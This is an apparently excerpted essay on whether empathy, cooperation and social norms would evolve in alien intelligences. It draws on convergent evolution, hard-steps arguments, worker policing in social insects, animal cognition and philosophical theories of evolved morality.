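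She also warns against what she calls the bundling fallacy, which is to assume that all the traits of one species would evolve together again. Many of the aliens in *Star Trek* are humanoid. The aliens in *Arrival* have bodies more like those of octopuses or squid, but Powell thinks this is the same mistake, because they are still modeled on a whole animal from Earth, as if its body and its intelligence would evolve together again.

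Conway Morris's prediction that something analogous to a human would evolve is open to the same objection. If camera eyes, grasping limbs, large brains, language and cumulative culture each had an independent 1 in 2 chance of evolving in a given lineage, the chance of getting all five would be 1 in 32. It would be higher if some of these traits made others more likely, as free hands might make a large brain more useful, but that needs its own evidence. Human empathy also occurs together with other traits, including milk, long childhoods and shared care of the young, and an intelligent species could have any of these without the rest.

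Powell thinks complex minds evolve repeatedly, but that cumulative culture, in which people keep and improve skills over generations, may be a rare accident. Humans had the necessary anatomy, and probably language and close cooperation, for hundreds of thousands of years before their culture clearly began to build on itself. For about 99 per cent of their existence, she says, they had no more effect on their surroundings than other social carnivores. Around 70,000 to 75,000 years ago, the breeding population may have fallen to about 2,000. She thinks one could list 30 or 40 separate adaptations that cumulative culture needed, many of which evolved for unrelated reasons. Upright walking, for example, freed the hands millions of years before anyone made much use of them for fine work.

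The long delay is evidence that intelligence alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence of an accident, because external conditions, such as an unstable climate or a scattered population, could have held culture back until they changed. Such a delay might end predictably on other planets.

A critical review of Powell's book, *Contingency and Convergence*, argues that she ignores contrary evidence at several key points and shows at best how minds could have come to be common. It also calls the book anthropocentric because Powell looks for human-like abilities across the tree of life and then reserves cumulative culture for humans. Powell sees the study of convergence as a way to escape human-centred thinking, but the reviewer has a point about which traits people choose to count, since few ask whether elephants' trunks would evolve on other planets. This criticism does not affect her rule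 about discounting repetitions among close relatives, which applies equally well to trunks.

### Why our own case tells us so little

The existence of humans is weak evidence that intelligent species with empathy are common. Anyone who asks whether intelligent life is common must belong to an intelligent species, whether the universe contains a billion of them or one. This is called an observer selection effect. The effect is weaker for empathy, since a species without it could also wonder about other minds. But people ask about empathy in particular because they have it, and a species with some other social emotion would probably ask about that one.

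Suppose someone gives equal odds to two hypotheses, one that empathy is common and evolves in 80 per cent of intelligent lineages, and the other that it is rare and evolves in 10 per cent. To update on a finding, they multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the finding would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Each row of the table starts again from even odds, and the figures are illustrative.

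| Finding | Chance if empathy is common | Chance if empathy is rare | New probability that it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species asking the question has empathy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A close relative of that species has it too | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A distant lineage evolved it separately | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| A distant, intelligent lineage lacks it | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Our own empathy is not evidence about whether empathy would evolve again, because under both hypotheses the species asking the question was certain to have it. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. A chimpanzee's empathy is almost no evidence, because it probably has the same origin as ours. A separate origin is strong evidence because, as Powell observes, we could have asked the question even if minds had evolved only once on our planet.

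The result also depends on how the researchers searched. If they examined 20 distant lineages and reported only that at least one had empathy, the finding would be almost certain if empathy were common and 88 per cent likely even if it were rare. The probability that empathy is common would then rise only to 53 per cent, because the report would leave out how many of the lineages lacked it.

A separate origin can also be less independent than it looks. Powell thinks arthropods evolved brains first and that their hunting set off an arms race among other animals. If vertebrates would not have evolved complex brains without that arms race, then any vertebrate intelligent enough to look for a second origin of minds was bound to find one in arthropods.

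### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a much bolder conclusion from observer selection in 1983. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter reasoned that if intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be an odd coincidence if intelligent life usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, so only a few planets ever produce it.

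On this view, our ancestors got through one or more "hard steps". Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n equally hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. With one hard step, half of the planets that succeed do so in the first half of the time available. With five, only 1 in 32 do, and success comes on average five-sixths of the way through. The Earth will probably become uninhabitable for land plants in 1 to 2 billion years, long before the Sun dies. Humans therefore arrived about 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the time available, which fits several hard steps better than one.

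In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether the evolution of intelligent life required any highly improbable steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Each seems to have happened once, and people usually infer that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first lineage to acquire a trait may fill the available space or change the environment so that no other lineage can acquire it. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began. Or the trait may have evolved several times, but all the other lineages died out and left no known trace.

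Evidence that a trait evolved more than once could easily vanish. The ancestors of plants and algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently did much the same thing around 100 million years ago. Many biologists had thought that this happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

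Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the Earth could not have supported them earlier. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59 per cent as much oxygen as in today's air at sea level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Astronomers could help test it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen were not improbable, oxygen should be common on the older ones.

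The oxygen record explains why no species built cities a billion years ago, but not why only one lineage has done so in the past 400 million years. The idea that an early arrival blocks later ones is more useful here. Humans may have helped drive Neanderthals extinct, although researchers dispute this. A species with cumulative culture that spread over the planet would leave little room for another. Human culture could therefore be unique on Earth without being improbable.

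Even if Carter were right about how common intelligent species are, we couldn't infer from that what they are like. They could be extremely rare and nearly all empathic, or common and mostly indifferent to one another.

### A test for cooperation, empathy and norms

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any trait:

1. What does it do, apart from the way humans do it and the other traits that accompany it in humans?
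2. How often has it evolved in lineages that did not inherit the same machinery for it?
3. How many lineages faced the same problem and did without it?
4. If it evolved only once, was it improbable, did the first species to have it block the others, or has the evidence disappeared?
5. Would the conditions that favoured it be common among intelligent species?

Cooperation is a good candidate to evolve again, because bacteria, soybeans, cleaner fish and starlings all cooperate and have little in common that would explain it. But leopards have good brains and hunt alone, so a species can evolve intelligence with little cooperation outside the family. Whether intelligent aliens would cooperate therefore depends mostly on whether they would need one another.

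Researchers have to divide empathy into its components before they can count its origins. Neither emotional contagion in mice and zebrafish nor consolation in ravens and chimpanzees is much like the separate origin that raised the estimate to 89 per cent in the table, because these animals have a shared inheritance. Good evidence of concern for others in an insect or an octopus would come closer. Failing to find such concern in solitary species would mean less, because they have little occasion to help others.

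Whether social norms would evolve again depends heavily on what following a norm requires. Powell argues that some insects have norms too, if following a norm requires only rules that ordinary group members enforce on one another. Norms in this broad sense are more likely to evolve on other planets, but predicting that aliens will have them is much less informative, since aliens could police one another as strictly as honeybees do without ever feeling that anything was wrong.

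## Insects, octopuses and other independent cases on Earth

Insects and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and both lineages have since evolved complex brains and elaborate societies. Octopuses also evolved large brains, but they mostly live alone. Insects and octopuses are the closest thing biologists have to minds from another planet, and some traits that occur together in humans, such as large brains and social living, occur separately in them.

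### Bees that eat one another's eggs

A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she has ovaries and can produce sons, because unfertilized eggs become males. She is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to the queen's (1/4), so kin selection should favour laying eggs. Yet workers produce almost none of the males in a colony that has a queen. Ratnieks's *Male Production* describes a study that used an inherited body colour to identify workers' sons among thousands of males. They made up about one in a thousand.

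The reason is that other workers eat the eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. In 1989 Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers into other colonies. Within an hour, bees had removed many of the workers' eggs but left the queens' eggs alone. All 15 colonies discriminated in this way.

Whether selection favours it depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4 and half sisters 1/4. If the queen has n equally successful mates, two workers have the same father with probability 1/n, so their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2n). A worker passes half of her genes to her son, so another worker's relatedness to him is half as large:

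r = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Queen's mates | Worker's relatedness to her own sons | To other workers' sons | To the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so selection works against destroying other workers' eggs. If the queen has mated with two males, the worker is equally related to both. With more than two, selection favours destroying other workers' eggs so that the colony rears the queen's sons instead. A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so in a honeybee colony, where the queen mates with about ten males, selection favours workers that lay eggs and eat those laid by other workers.

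### How well the prediction holds

Christopher Starr suggested this in 1984, before anyone had seen honeybees police one another. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers later compared 41 species of bees, wasps and ants. Workers policed one another in all seven species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the other 34. Genetic data from 90 species show a similar pattern. Workers produced an average of 0.14 per cent of males where they were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

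An earlier, smaller comparison of 50 species, Hammond and Keller's *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. In 43 of these species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of the 43 they produced fewer than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller think policing evolved largely because unchecked egg-laying makes a colony less productive, since workers that lay eggs spend time competing with one another instead of finding food.

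*Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that even small effects on a colony's productivity can reverse what relatedness alone predicts about policing. A simple count suggests why. Suppose a colony rears 100 young queens and 100 males, and 20 of the males would be workers' sons without policing. If the queen has mated with three males, replacing those 20 with her own sons raises a worker's summed relatedness to the brood from 65.8 to 66.7. That advantage would disappear if policing also cut the colony's output by a little over 1 per cent. If the queen has mated with only one male, policing lowers the sum from 102.5 to 100, but workers would still benefit from it if it raised output by more than 2.5 per cent.

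The European hornet may be an example. Its queens usually mate once, yet the workers police one another and produce no adult males. Olejarz and colleagues object that biologists count policing under multiple mating as support for the relatedness theory, but explain away policing under single mating as efficiency. The objection is fair, but it does not explain the difference between seven species out of seven and seven out of 34.

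Evidence on whether relatedness explains worker policing is mixed, both among closely related species and within single species. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* found that red wasp queens have an average of 1.5 effective mates and that workers produce 11 per cent of the males. In related wasps whose queens mate more often, workers produce hardly any. In the saxon wasp, a study of nine colonies found more policing where the queen had mated more than once, but a later study could not confirm this. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony whose queen had about 3.5 effective mates. Relatedness should favour policing in such a colony, but workers had produced 12 of its 18 males. Relatedness probably makes policing more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

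Policing also explains much of the workers' apparent self-sacrifice. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate that without policing, selection would favour egg-laying by 54 per cent of honeybee workers. About 40 per cent do lay in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, compared with at most one in a thousand in colonies with a queen. Across ten species, fewer workers lay where nestmates destroy more of the workers' eggs. When nestmates will almost certainly eat a worker's eggs, laying them wastes effort, so over many generations selection favours workers that don't lay.

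Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that coercion usually promotes inequality in insect societies but often promotes fairness in human ones. If an alien society reliably punished offenders, it might be doing so to protect the privileges of a single breeding female.

### Does a hive have norms?

In *Social norms and superorganisms*, Powell (2023) argues that bees, wasps, ants and termites have social norms in the same sense as people. In her account, a norm is a system of enforcement that settles conflicts between individuals and their group in the group's favour. Many members, or specialised enforcers, must act against offenders whoever they are, even when the offence does not harm the enforcers or their close kin. Different kinds of mind can do this, including humans, who use language and moral emotions, and ants, which use scents and inherited responses.

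Insects police more than egg-laying. Workers control how much food a larva gets, which stops most females from developing into queens, and they kill surplus queens that emerge anyway. In some ants without a queen caste, low-ranking workers attack a nestmate that tries to take over breeding. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe one such species, in which workers end the challenge by holding the challenger spread-eagled.

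Much cooperation among vertebrates fails Powell's test. Lions that leave the dangerous work to others suffer no retaliation from the rest of the pride. A male cleaner fish will chase his female partner if she bites a client, but he has a personal reason to, because he loses a meal if the client leaves.

Many philosophers think a norm requires more than enforcement. Martin Kusch denies that ants follow rules, because a rule-follower must have some concept of "correct" and "incorrect", and he cannot see how an ant could acquire one. Christine Korsgaard similarly thinks morality depends on being able to judge what one ought to do and act on that judgement.

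Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024), in *Are Ants not only ‘Social Insects’, but also ‘Nomic Insects’?*, are more open to the idea, but they distinguish rules that guide an animal's conduct from rules that merely describe it. Fire ants, for example, survive floods by linking their bodies into a raft. Researchers predicted how fast a raft would grow by assuming that ants follow three rules, including staying still while other ants are on top of them. If an ant moved anyway, the researchers would have to correct their description, but the ant would have done nothing wrong.

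Powell replies that building human psychology into the definition of a norm hides what humans and insects have in common. Similarly, defining eyes by how they work in vertebrates would imply that octopuses have none. She also notes that people follow many norms without realizing it. She suggests calling the insects' rules "functional social norms" for anyone who still wants to reserve the word "norm" for humans.

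The rule against laying eggs is more than a description of what bees do, because some workers break it and others respond. Cape honeybee workers can even lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. But an immune system also detects and destroys rogue cells, some of which evade it, and nobody thinks that cells have a sense of right and wrong. Powell has good grounds for saying that insect and human enforcement do the same job, but she concedes through the term she suggests that such enforcement need not involve any disapproval.

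Insects that eat eggs may also not all be enforcing a rule. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* points out that Florida carpenter ant workers are very unlikely to lay eggs while they have a fertile queen. They may simply destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. That explanation fits honeybees less well, since they spared eggs laid by other colonies' queens.

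Powell also argues that competition between colonies, rather than relatedness, explains policing. The comparison across species is evidence against this, since policing is much more common where relatedness favours it. But her account of norms does not depend on this claim, because a bee can treat all offenders alike even if policing evolved through its benefits to her kin.

Andrews and Westra (2021) suggest in *If Skill is Normative, Then Norms are Everywhere* that even honeybees may have norms of skill, which are an individual's own standards for performing a task well. If a bee flying home could sense that she was off course and correct herself, she would have a simple standard of correctness, though only for her own flight. To have anything like a human norm, she would also have to apply such a standard to other bees' conduct, and there is no evidence that any insect does.

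### Ants that treat the wounded

Ants also care for injured nestmates. Matabele ants in Africa raid termite nests, where termite soldiers often bite off the ants' legs. The biologist Erik Frank and colleagues found that other ants carry the injured home and lick their wounds. If a wound becomes infected, they treat it with an antimicrobial secretion, which reduces deaths by about 90 per cent.

The Florida carpenter ant has lost the gland that produces this secretion, and it amputates instead. In 2024 Frank and colleagues reported that when an ant had an infected wound on its upper leg, nestmates licked the wound and then bit off the whole leg, which took at least 40 minutes. Over 90 per cent of these ants survived, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those left alone. When the wound was on the lower leg, the ants only licked it, which raised survival from about 15 to 75 per cent. Infection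 seems to spread from the lower leg too quickly for such a slow amputation to stop it. When the researchers themselves amputated legs with lower-leg wounds, it did not help.

Kin selection easily explains why the behaviour evolved. A rescued worker can go back to helping a colony of relatives, and Frank's team estimated that rescue lets Matabele ant colonies grow nearly 30 per cent larger. The mechanism may be simple. An injured Matabele ant releases a chemical that attracts helpers. Ants with only minor injuries keep still and let others pick them up, while those that have lost most of their legs thrash about and get left behind. The helpers therefore avoid wasting effort on ants that are too badly hurt to save, without having to judge the injuries themselves.

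Rescue can be more flexible than this suggests. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied down ants of another species with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug away the sand and bit at the thread, which ants would never encounter in nature. They did not do this for ants from other colonies.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that an animal can act for a moral reason without reflecting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), he thinks it is enough that the animal reliably feels distress at a companion's distress and is moved by it to help. The ants help, but nobody has shown that they feel distress on a nestmate's behalf. Some experiments suggest that insects have states resembling emotions, so we should not assume that they feel nothing. But skilful treatment of the wounded would not be enough to show that aliens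 felt sympathy.

### Octopuses and cuttlefish

In her interview with Carroll, Powell describes the abilities of octopuses and cuttlefish as surprisingly sophisticated. Octopuses can learn to open jars to reach food. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues showed that cuttlefish will pass up a piece of prawn and wait up to 130 seconds for live shrimp, which they prefer. Researchers have sometimes linked such patience in apes and crows to social life or to storing food. Cuttlefish don't socialize or store food much, so their patience may have evolved because they hunt by staying hidden until the right moment.

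Most octopuses have little to do with one another except to mate or fight. A female guards her eggs but usually dies around the time they hatch, and in many species the young then drift away in the plankton. Most octopuses live for only a few years. They therefore have few opportunities to help relatives or exchange favours, and they never experience the parental affection from which Darwin thought social feeling grew.

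Some octopuses cooperate with fish. In the Red Sea, Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues filmed octopuses hunting alongside several species. The fish searched for prey, and the octopus flushed it out of crevices. Octopuses sometimes punched fish, especially those that hung around without helping search. This resembles punishing a free rider, but the octopus was protecting its own meal and no other octopus took part, so Powell would not count it as a norm.

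Octopuses may also have some capacity to tolerate company. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few of them the drug MDMA, which makes people more sociable. The animals then spent more time near another octopus, which they had tended to avoid before. The experiment was very small, and approaching another animal doesn't show concern for it. But the drug acts on a protein that octopuses and humans both inherited from a distant ancestor, so if the result holds up, octopuses are a less independent case than their anatomy suggests.

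Like leopards, octopuses show that considerable intelligence can evolve without much cooperation. They provide little evidence about whether an intelligent species that lived in groups would develop empathy. They may also be a poor guide to any aliens that humans could detect, because an animal that learns alone and dies young cannot easily build on what earlier generations discovered.

### Crows, dolphins and elephants

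Ravens, dolphins and elephants are intelligent and highly social, and they show more signs of concern for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites reports of consolation in rooks, ravens and dolphins, and of dolphins helping members of their group give birth. In one of the best-documented cases, Iain Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues watched an elephant called Eleanor collapse in Kenya in 2003. Grace, the matriarch of a different family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor to her feet. When Eleanor fell again, Grace stayed with her for at least an hour. Eleanor died the next morning. This was a single event, and the two families may have known each other well, but it suggests that an elephant's concern can reach beyond her own family.

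Intelligent animals with rich social lives can still be violent. Male bottlenose dolphins form alliances that can last for decades and use them to herd females by force. Dolphins also sometimes kill calves of their own species.

There is much less evidence that these animals enforce norms. In experiments by Jorg Massen and colleagues, pairs of ravens pulled strings together to get food, and some stopped cooperating with a partner that had stolen their share. This kind of partner choice protects only the raven that was robbed. Even de Waal saw little evidence that animals other than humans judge conduct that does not affect them directly.

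Birgit Wrage and colleagues have drawn on the African philosophy of ubuntu, which emphasizes how people depend on one another, to argue that elephants nevertheless form moral communities. Elephants meet their two criteria because they care for their young and vulnerable together and follow elders who do not coerce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that elephants may practise these values without a concept of them. The argument therefore helps describe elephant life, but it does not establish whether an elephant would object if another behaved badly.

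All these animals are more closely related to humans than insects and octopuses are. Dolphins and elephants evolved large brains separately from apes, but they inherited maternal care, and the hormones that support it, from the same early mammals as apes did. They are therefore good evidence about what mammals become when they evolve intelligence and live in lasting groups. Ravens are somewhat more independent, because birds and mammals probably evolved prolonged care of their young separately, though ravens and humans still share what all vertebrates inherited.

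In the table below, only vertebrates show clear signs of empathy, and only insects clearly enforce rules on behalf of a group. The two traits therefore need not evolve together, although humans have both. An invertebrate lineage as intelligent as ravens and as social as ants would be the best test of whether social intelligence tends to produce empathy, but none is known.

| Lineage | Intelligence | Cooperation | Enforced norms | Signs of empathy | Independence from the human case |
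|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybees and ants | Flexible learning with very small brains | Extensive within the colony | Yes, if enforcement is enough | None established, despite rescue and wound care | High, though they share nerve cells and many genes with us |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Considerable | Little with their own species; some octopuses hunt with fish | None known | None known, but few occasions for it | High, for the same reasons |
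| Crows and ravens | High | Lasting pairs and alliances | Little evidence beyond partner choice | Consolation in ravens and rooks | Partial: separate large brains, shared vertebrate hormones |
| Dolphins | High | Long-lasting alliances and help with births | Little evidence | Consolation | Low: separate large brains, shared mammalian care |
| Elephants | High | Shared care of calves | Little evidence | Help for the sick and dying | Low, for the same reasons as dolphins |

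## Predictions about the values of other intelligent species

Nobody has met another species with a moral code, so predictions about what such a species would value are based on argument, and they differ widely. Some writers expect aliens to keep promises and share fairly, because they would face the same problems human ancestors did. Other writers can easily imagine aliens who think it right to kill their parents.

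### The same problems, the same rules

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry holds that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, draws seven such problems from biology and game theory and predicts that people will regard the behaviour that solves each one as good: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. If the theory is right, any intelligent species that faced the same problems should have similar moral rules.

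In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory against anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 cases in which people judged one of the seven kinds of behaviour, and in 961 they approved of it. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

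This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of these things. But the researchers looked only for the seven kinds of behaviour, so they could not learn how much of morality lies outside them. People who agree on the list can also disagree about what to do when two items conflict, as bravery and property did in Chuuk, and about who counts as a member of the group. All 60 societies are human, so they count as a single case for predicting the values of aliens.

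The games behind the theory also have more than one solution. Suppose two animals want the same burrow, which is worth 2 to either of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the burrow or suffering an injury worth −4, so fighting is worth −1 on average. Where owners always fight and intruders always leave, an intruder does best to leave, which looks like respect for property. The same calculation supports the opposite rule, in which intruders always fight and owners always leave. A Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, seems to follow something like this opposite rule. When one spider runs into another's hiding place, the occupant usually darts out and looks for somewhere else.

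### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled fair division in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Two players each demand some number of slices from a ten-slice cake. If the demands add up to ten or fewer, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Strategies that win more cake become more common in the next generation. Skyrms started the model from thousands of random mixtures of strategies, and about 62 per cent of them ended with everyone demanding five slices.

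Most of the others ended with some players demanding four slices and the rest demanding six. A player who demands four always gets four. One who demands six gets six from a modest partner and nothing from another greedy one, which averages four if two-thirds of the population are modest. A player who demands five in this population gets five two-thirds of the time, or 3.3 on average, so fair players die out. The population then stays at an average of four slices each, although everyone would get five if they all demanded five.

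Equal division does better if players tend to meet others like themselves. If players are sure to meet their own type in more than about 13 per cent of meetings, and the other meetings are random, fair players can invade the mixture of fours and sixes. Jason McKenzie Alexander and Skyrms later found that equal division nearly always took over when players bargained with their neighbours and copied the most successful ones. Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny objected that greedy players benefit from seeking out modest partners, and that if they can, unequal division becomes more likely.

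The figure of 62 per cent gives every starting mixture equal weight, but real populations need not start at random, so it is not the probability that aliens would be fair. It also assumes that players cannot tell each other apart. If one player is always visibly larger, the rule "large takes six, small takes four" divides the whole cake, and neither player gains by departing from it alone. The folk theorem shows that many more arrangements can be stable when players deal with each other repeatedly.

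Even a species that always divided things equally might not think equality mattered. It could treat equal shares as a convenient rule that could have been different, like driving on the left. The shared-problems argument thus gives good reason to expect aliens to have some way of settling disputes and rewarding help, but much less reason to expect them to settle disputes as we do or feel the same way about it.

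### Different ancestors, different duties

The philosopher Michael Ruse puts far more weight on ancestry. Ruse (1985), in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, extended the question to other planets. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, cites that essay, then forthcoming, to support the claim that humans might have felt morally bound to eat their children if they had descended from cave dwellers instead of savannah primates. Ruse also uses this contingency to argue against moral realism. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, distinguishes this argument from other evolutionary challenges.

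Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, explain how ancestry could have this effect. They argue that people inherit "epigenetic rules", biases in how the mind develops that make some choices feel more natural than others. Their main moral example is incest between siblings. Children who live closely together until about age six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other as adults. Researchers found this even among unrelated children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim. Selection probably favoured this response because inbred children are more often ill. Many societies then turned the aversion into a formal prohibition.

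A species with a different history would have different biases. Ruse and Wilson say we can easily imagine intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism, incest, killing their parents, eating one another's faeces and a love of darkness and decay highly moral. They point out that many animals do some of these things. They also see no evidence that any single set of moral premises would best help every civilised species survive, whatever its form or home planet.

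Such a species may be harder to conceive of than it seems. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, argues that imaginary aliens can inform moral argument only if they could exist in a universe like ours, and so could have evolved. Kracher quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that philosophers often claim they can imagine a tribe with some strange custom without actually doing so. Ruse and Wilson describe their aliens in one sentence, without explaining how the aliens live or why these habits would help them.

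Some of the habits are plausible in context. Termites eat one another's faeces, which passes on microbes that help them digest wood. In some spider species, the young eat their mother. Hamilton's rule can favour her sacrifice if she is unlikely to breed again, because she loses few future offspring and each of the young she feeds has a relatedness of 1/2 to her. If such spiders were intelligent, they might consider it shameful for an old mother to refuse.

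But these examples are closer to human morality than they first appear. Eating faeces disgusts people, but it need not wrong anyone. The spiders' custom would horrify us, but we also think parents should make sacrifices for their children. Like Darwin's moral bees and us, the two species would share a general value but differ greatly in what it required.

Ruse and Wilson's account of human morality also implies more moral agreement between species than their conclusion suggests. They trace morality to kin selection and reciprocal altruism, and suggest that philosophers' emphasis on fairness reflects reciprocal altruism. If so, aliens who exchanged favours would have some reason to develop an idea of fairness too. The argument from ancestry is strongest for attitudes to disgust, sex, food, death and family duties, which depend heavily on how a species lives and reproduces.

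Ruse's most radical example involves attitudes instead of customs. He imagines social beings who think they have a moral duty to hate everyone, but who cooperate most of the time because they know that everyone else is out to get them. This society is conceivable, but one of Ruse's own arguments makes it less likely. He thinks humans evolved a moral sense because working out the benefit of every favour would take too much time and brainpower, and it is quicker to feel that helping is right. Without that shortcut, the haters would have to calculate when to suppress their hatred, or evolve some other habit that made them cooperate without thinking.

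### Could a morality be radically different?

Other writers think that the conditions for having a morality restrict what it could be like. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss has considered which traits a moral species must have. Ruse and Wilson define ethics as thought and action governed by a sense of obligation. By that definition, a moral creature must be able to want something other than what it feels obliged to do. It also needs enough foresight to compare the two, and if its rules are shared, it must be able to notice when others break them.

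These requirements put some limits on the rules. Lying could not be everyone's duty for long, because people would stop believing one another and lies would no longer deceive anybody. A duty to kill every neighbour could not last either, because soon no neighbours would be left. But many unpleasant systems would meet these requirements, including one that required honesty only toward members of one's own caste.

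The historian of science Robert Richards (2019) makes the much stronger claim, in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, that a radically different moral system is impossible and that we cannot even coherently conceive of one. He still agrees with Darwin that our moral capacity evolved. In a 1986 defence of evolutionary ethics, he had argued that evolution gave people altruistic motives and that acting morally means acting from such motives for the good of the community. If that is what "moral" means, aliens who cared nothing for their community's good would have no morality, rather than a different one.

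Translation raises a similar problem. Suppose explorers on Andromeda hear the inhabitants praise certain acts as "gorp". If gorp acts usually help others, keep agreements or protect the weak, the explorers may reasonably translate the word as "right". If gorp acts have nothing in common with what humans call right, there seems to be no more reason to translate it as "right" than as "fashionable" or "delicious". Ruse and Wilson say that one species' ethical code cannot be translated into another's, but they still need a reason to call it an ethical code.

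One reply is that the code counts as moral because of the role it plays. If the Andromedans feel guilty when they fail to do gorp acts, punish others who fail and teach their children to do better, "right" may be a good translation of "gorp", even if the acts seem bizarre to us. People can feel guilty for not doing something that outsiders condemn, as in Darwin's story of the revenge killing. Richards's argument therefore works only if morality must have a particular content. It also offers little practical reassurance, because aliens with no morality by this definition could still have firm rules, which might require them to kill us.

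In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, the philosopher Rolston (2014) suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Human brains evolved to deal with things we can see and touch, yet physicists have learned about quarks and pulsars. Rolston reasons that if people can discover truths about matters so far from their ancestors' lives, they may also be able to discover moral truths that hold for other species. Rolston also argues that the major religions' concern for all peoples is hard to explain as a product of genes or local tradition.

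The comparison with physics shows that an evolved mind need not be limited to what was useful to its ancestors. It does not show that errors in ethics can be corrected as they can in physics, where a failed prediction can expose a wrong theory. It is less clear what would correct a species with a wrong ethic. Rolston's claim is also about what is true, and aliens might fail to recognise a truth. Even if they accepted the Golden Rule, we could not infer from it how they behaved. For example, the old mother spider, having eaten her own mother, might want her young to eat her and consider this fair. Rolston accepts that we cannot specify what love, justice and freedom would be in other forms of life.

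### Do only peaceful civilisations last?

A civilisation that humans could detect would probably be much older than ours, so it must have avoided destroying itself. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, infers that it would be morally advanced, because civilisations that combine superior technology with inferior morals are unstable and destroy themselves within perhaps 100,000 to a million years. Survivors must have learned to live together peacefully, and Lemarchand suggests that they might extend the same benevolence to other worlds.

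Albert Harrison draws on human history in the opening chapter of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014). He favours a "pronoid" view, that cooperative societies last longer, over a "paranoid" view, that societies last by threatening and conquering others. In one study he cites, the share of people living in democracies rose from 4 per cent in 1840 to 57 per cent in 2000. In another, no two democracies went to war with each other. He also describes models in which states that never start wars, but defend one another when attacked, outlast more selfish states.

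The trend toward democracy has since weakened, and the V-Dem Institute has reported years of decline in democracy worldwide. A more basic difficulty is that Harrison's evidence concerns peace among members of one group, democracies, which do fight states outside it. Democracies also share a planet, trade constantly and can retaliate if attacked, whereas two civilisations many light years apart might deal with each other only once.

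A civilisation can avoid destroying itself by being peaceful at home and still be ruthless toward outsiders. Suppose 300 civilisations acquire weapons that could destroy them. A hundred are violent at home, a hundred are peaceful at home but ruthless toward outsiders, and a hundred are peaceful toward everyone. If 90 per cent of the violent group and 10 per cent of each of the other groups destroy themselves, 10 violent civilisations and 90 of each other kind remain. The share that is peaceful at home rises from 67 to 95 per cent, but half of these civilisations are still ruthless toward outsiders, because self-destruction removes only the traits that cause it. Peace at home does not require kindness either, since a tyranny that watched everyone closely enough might also prevent its citizens from using such weapons.

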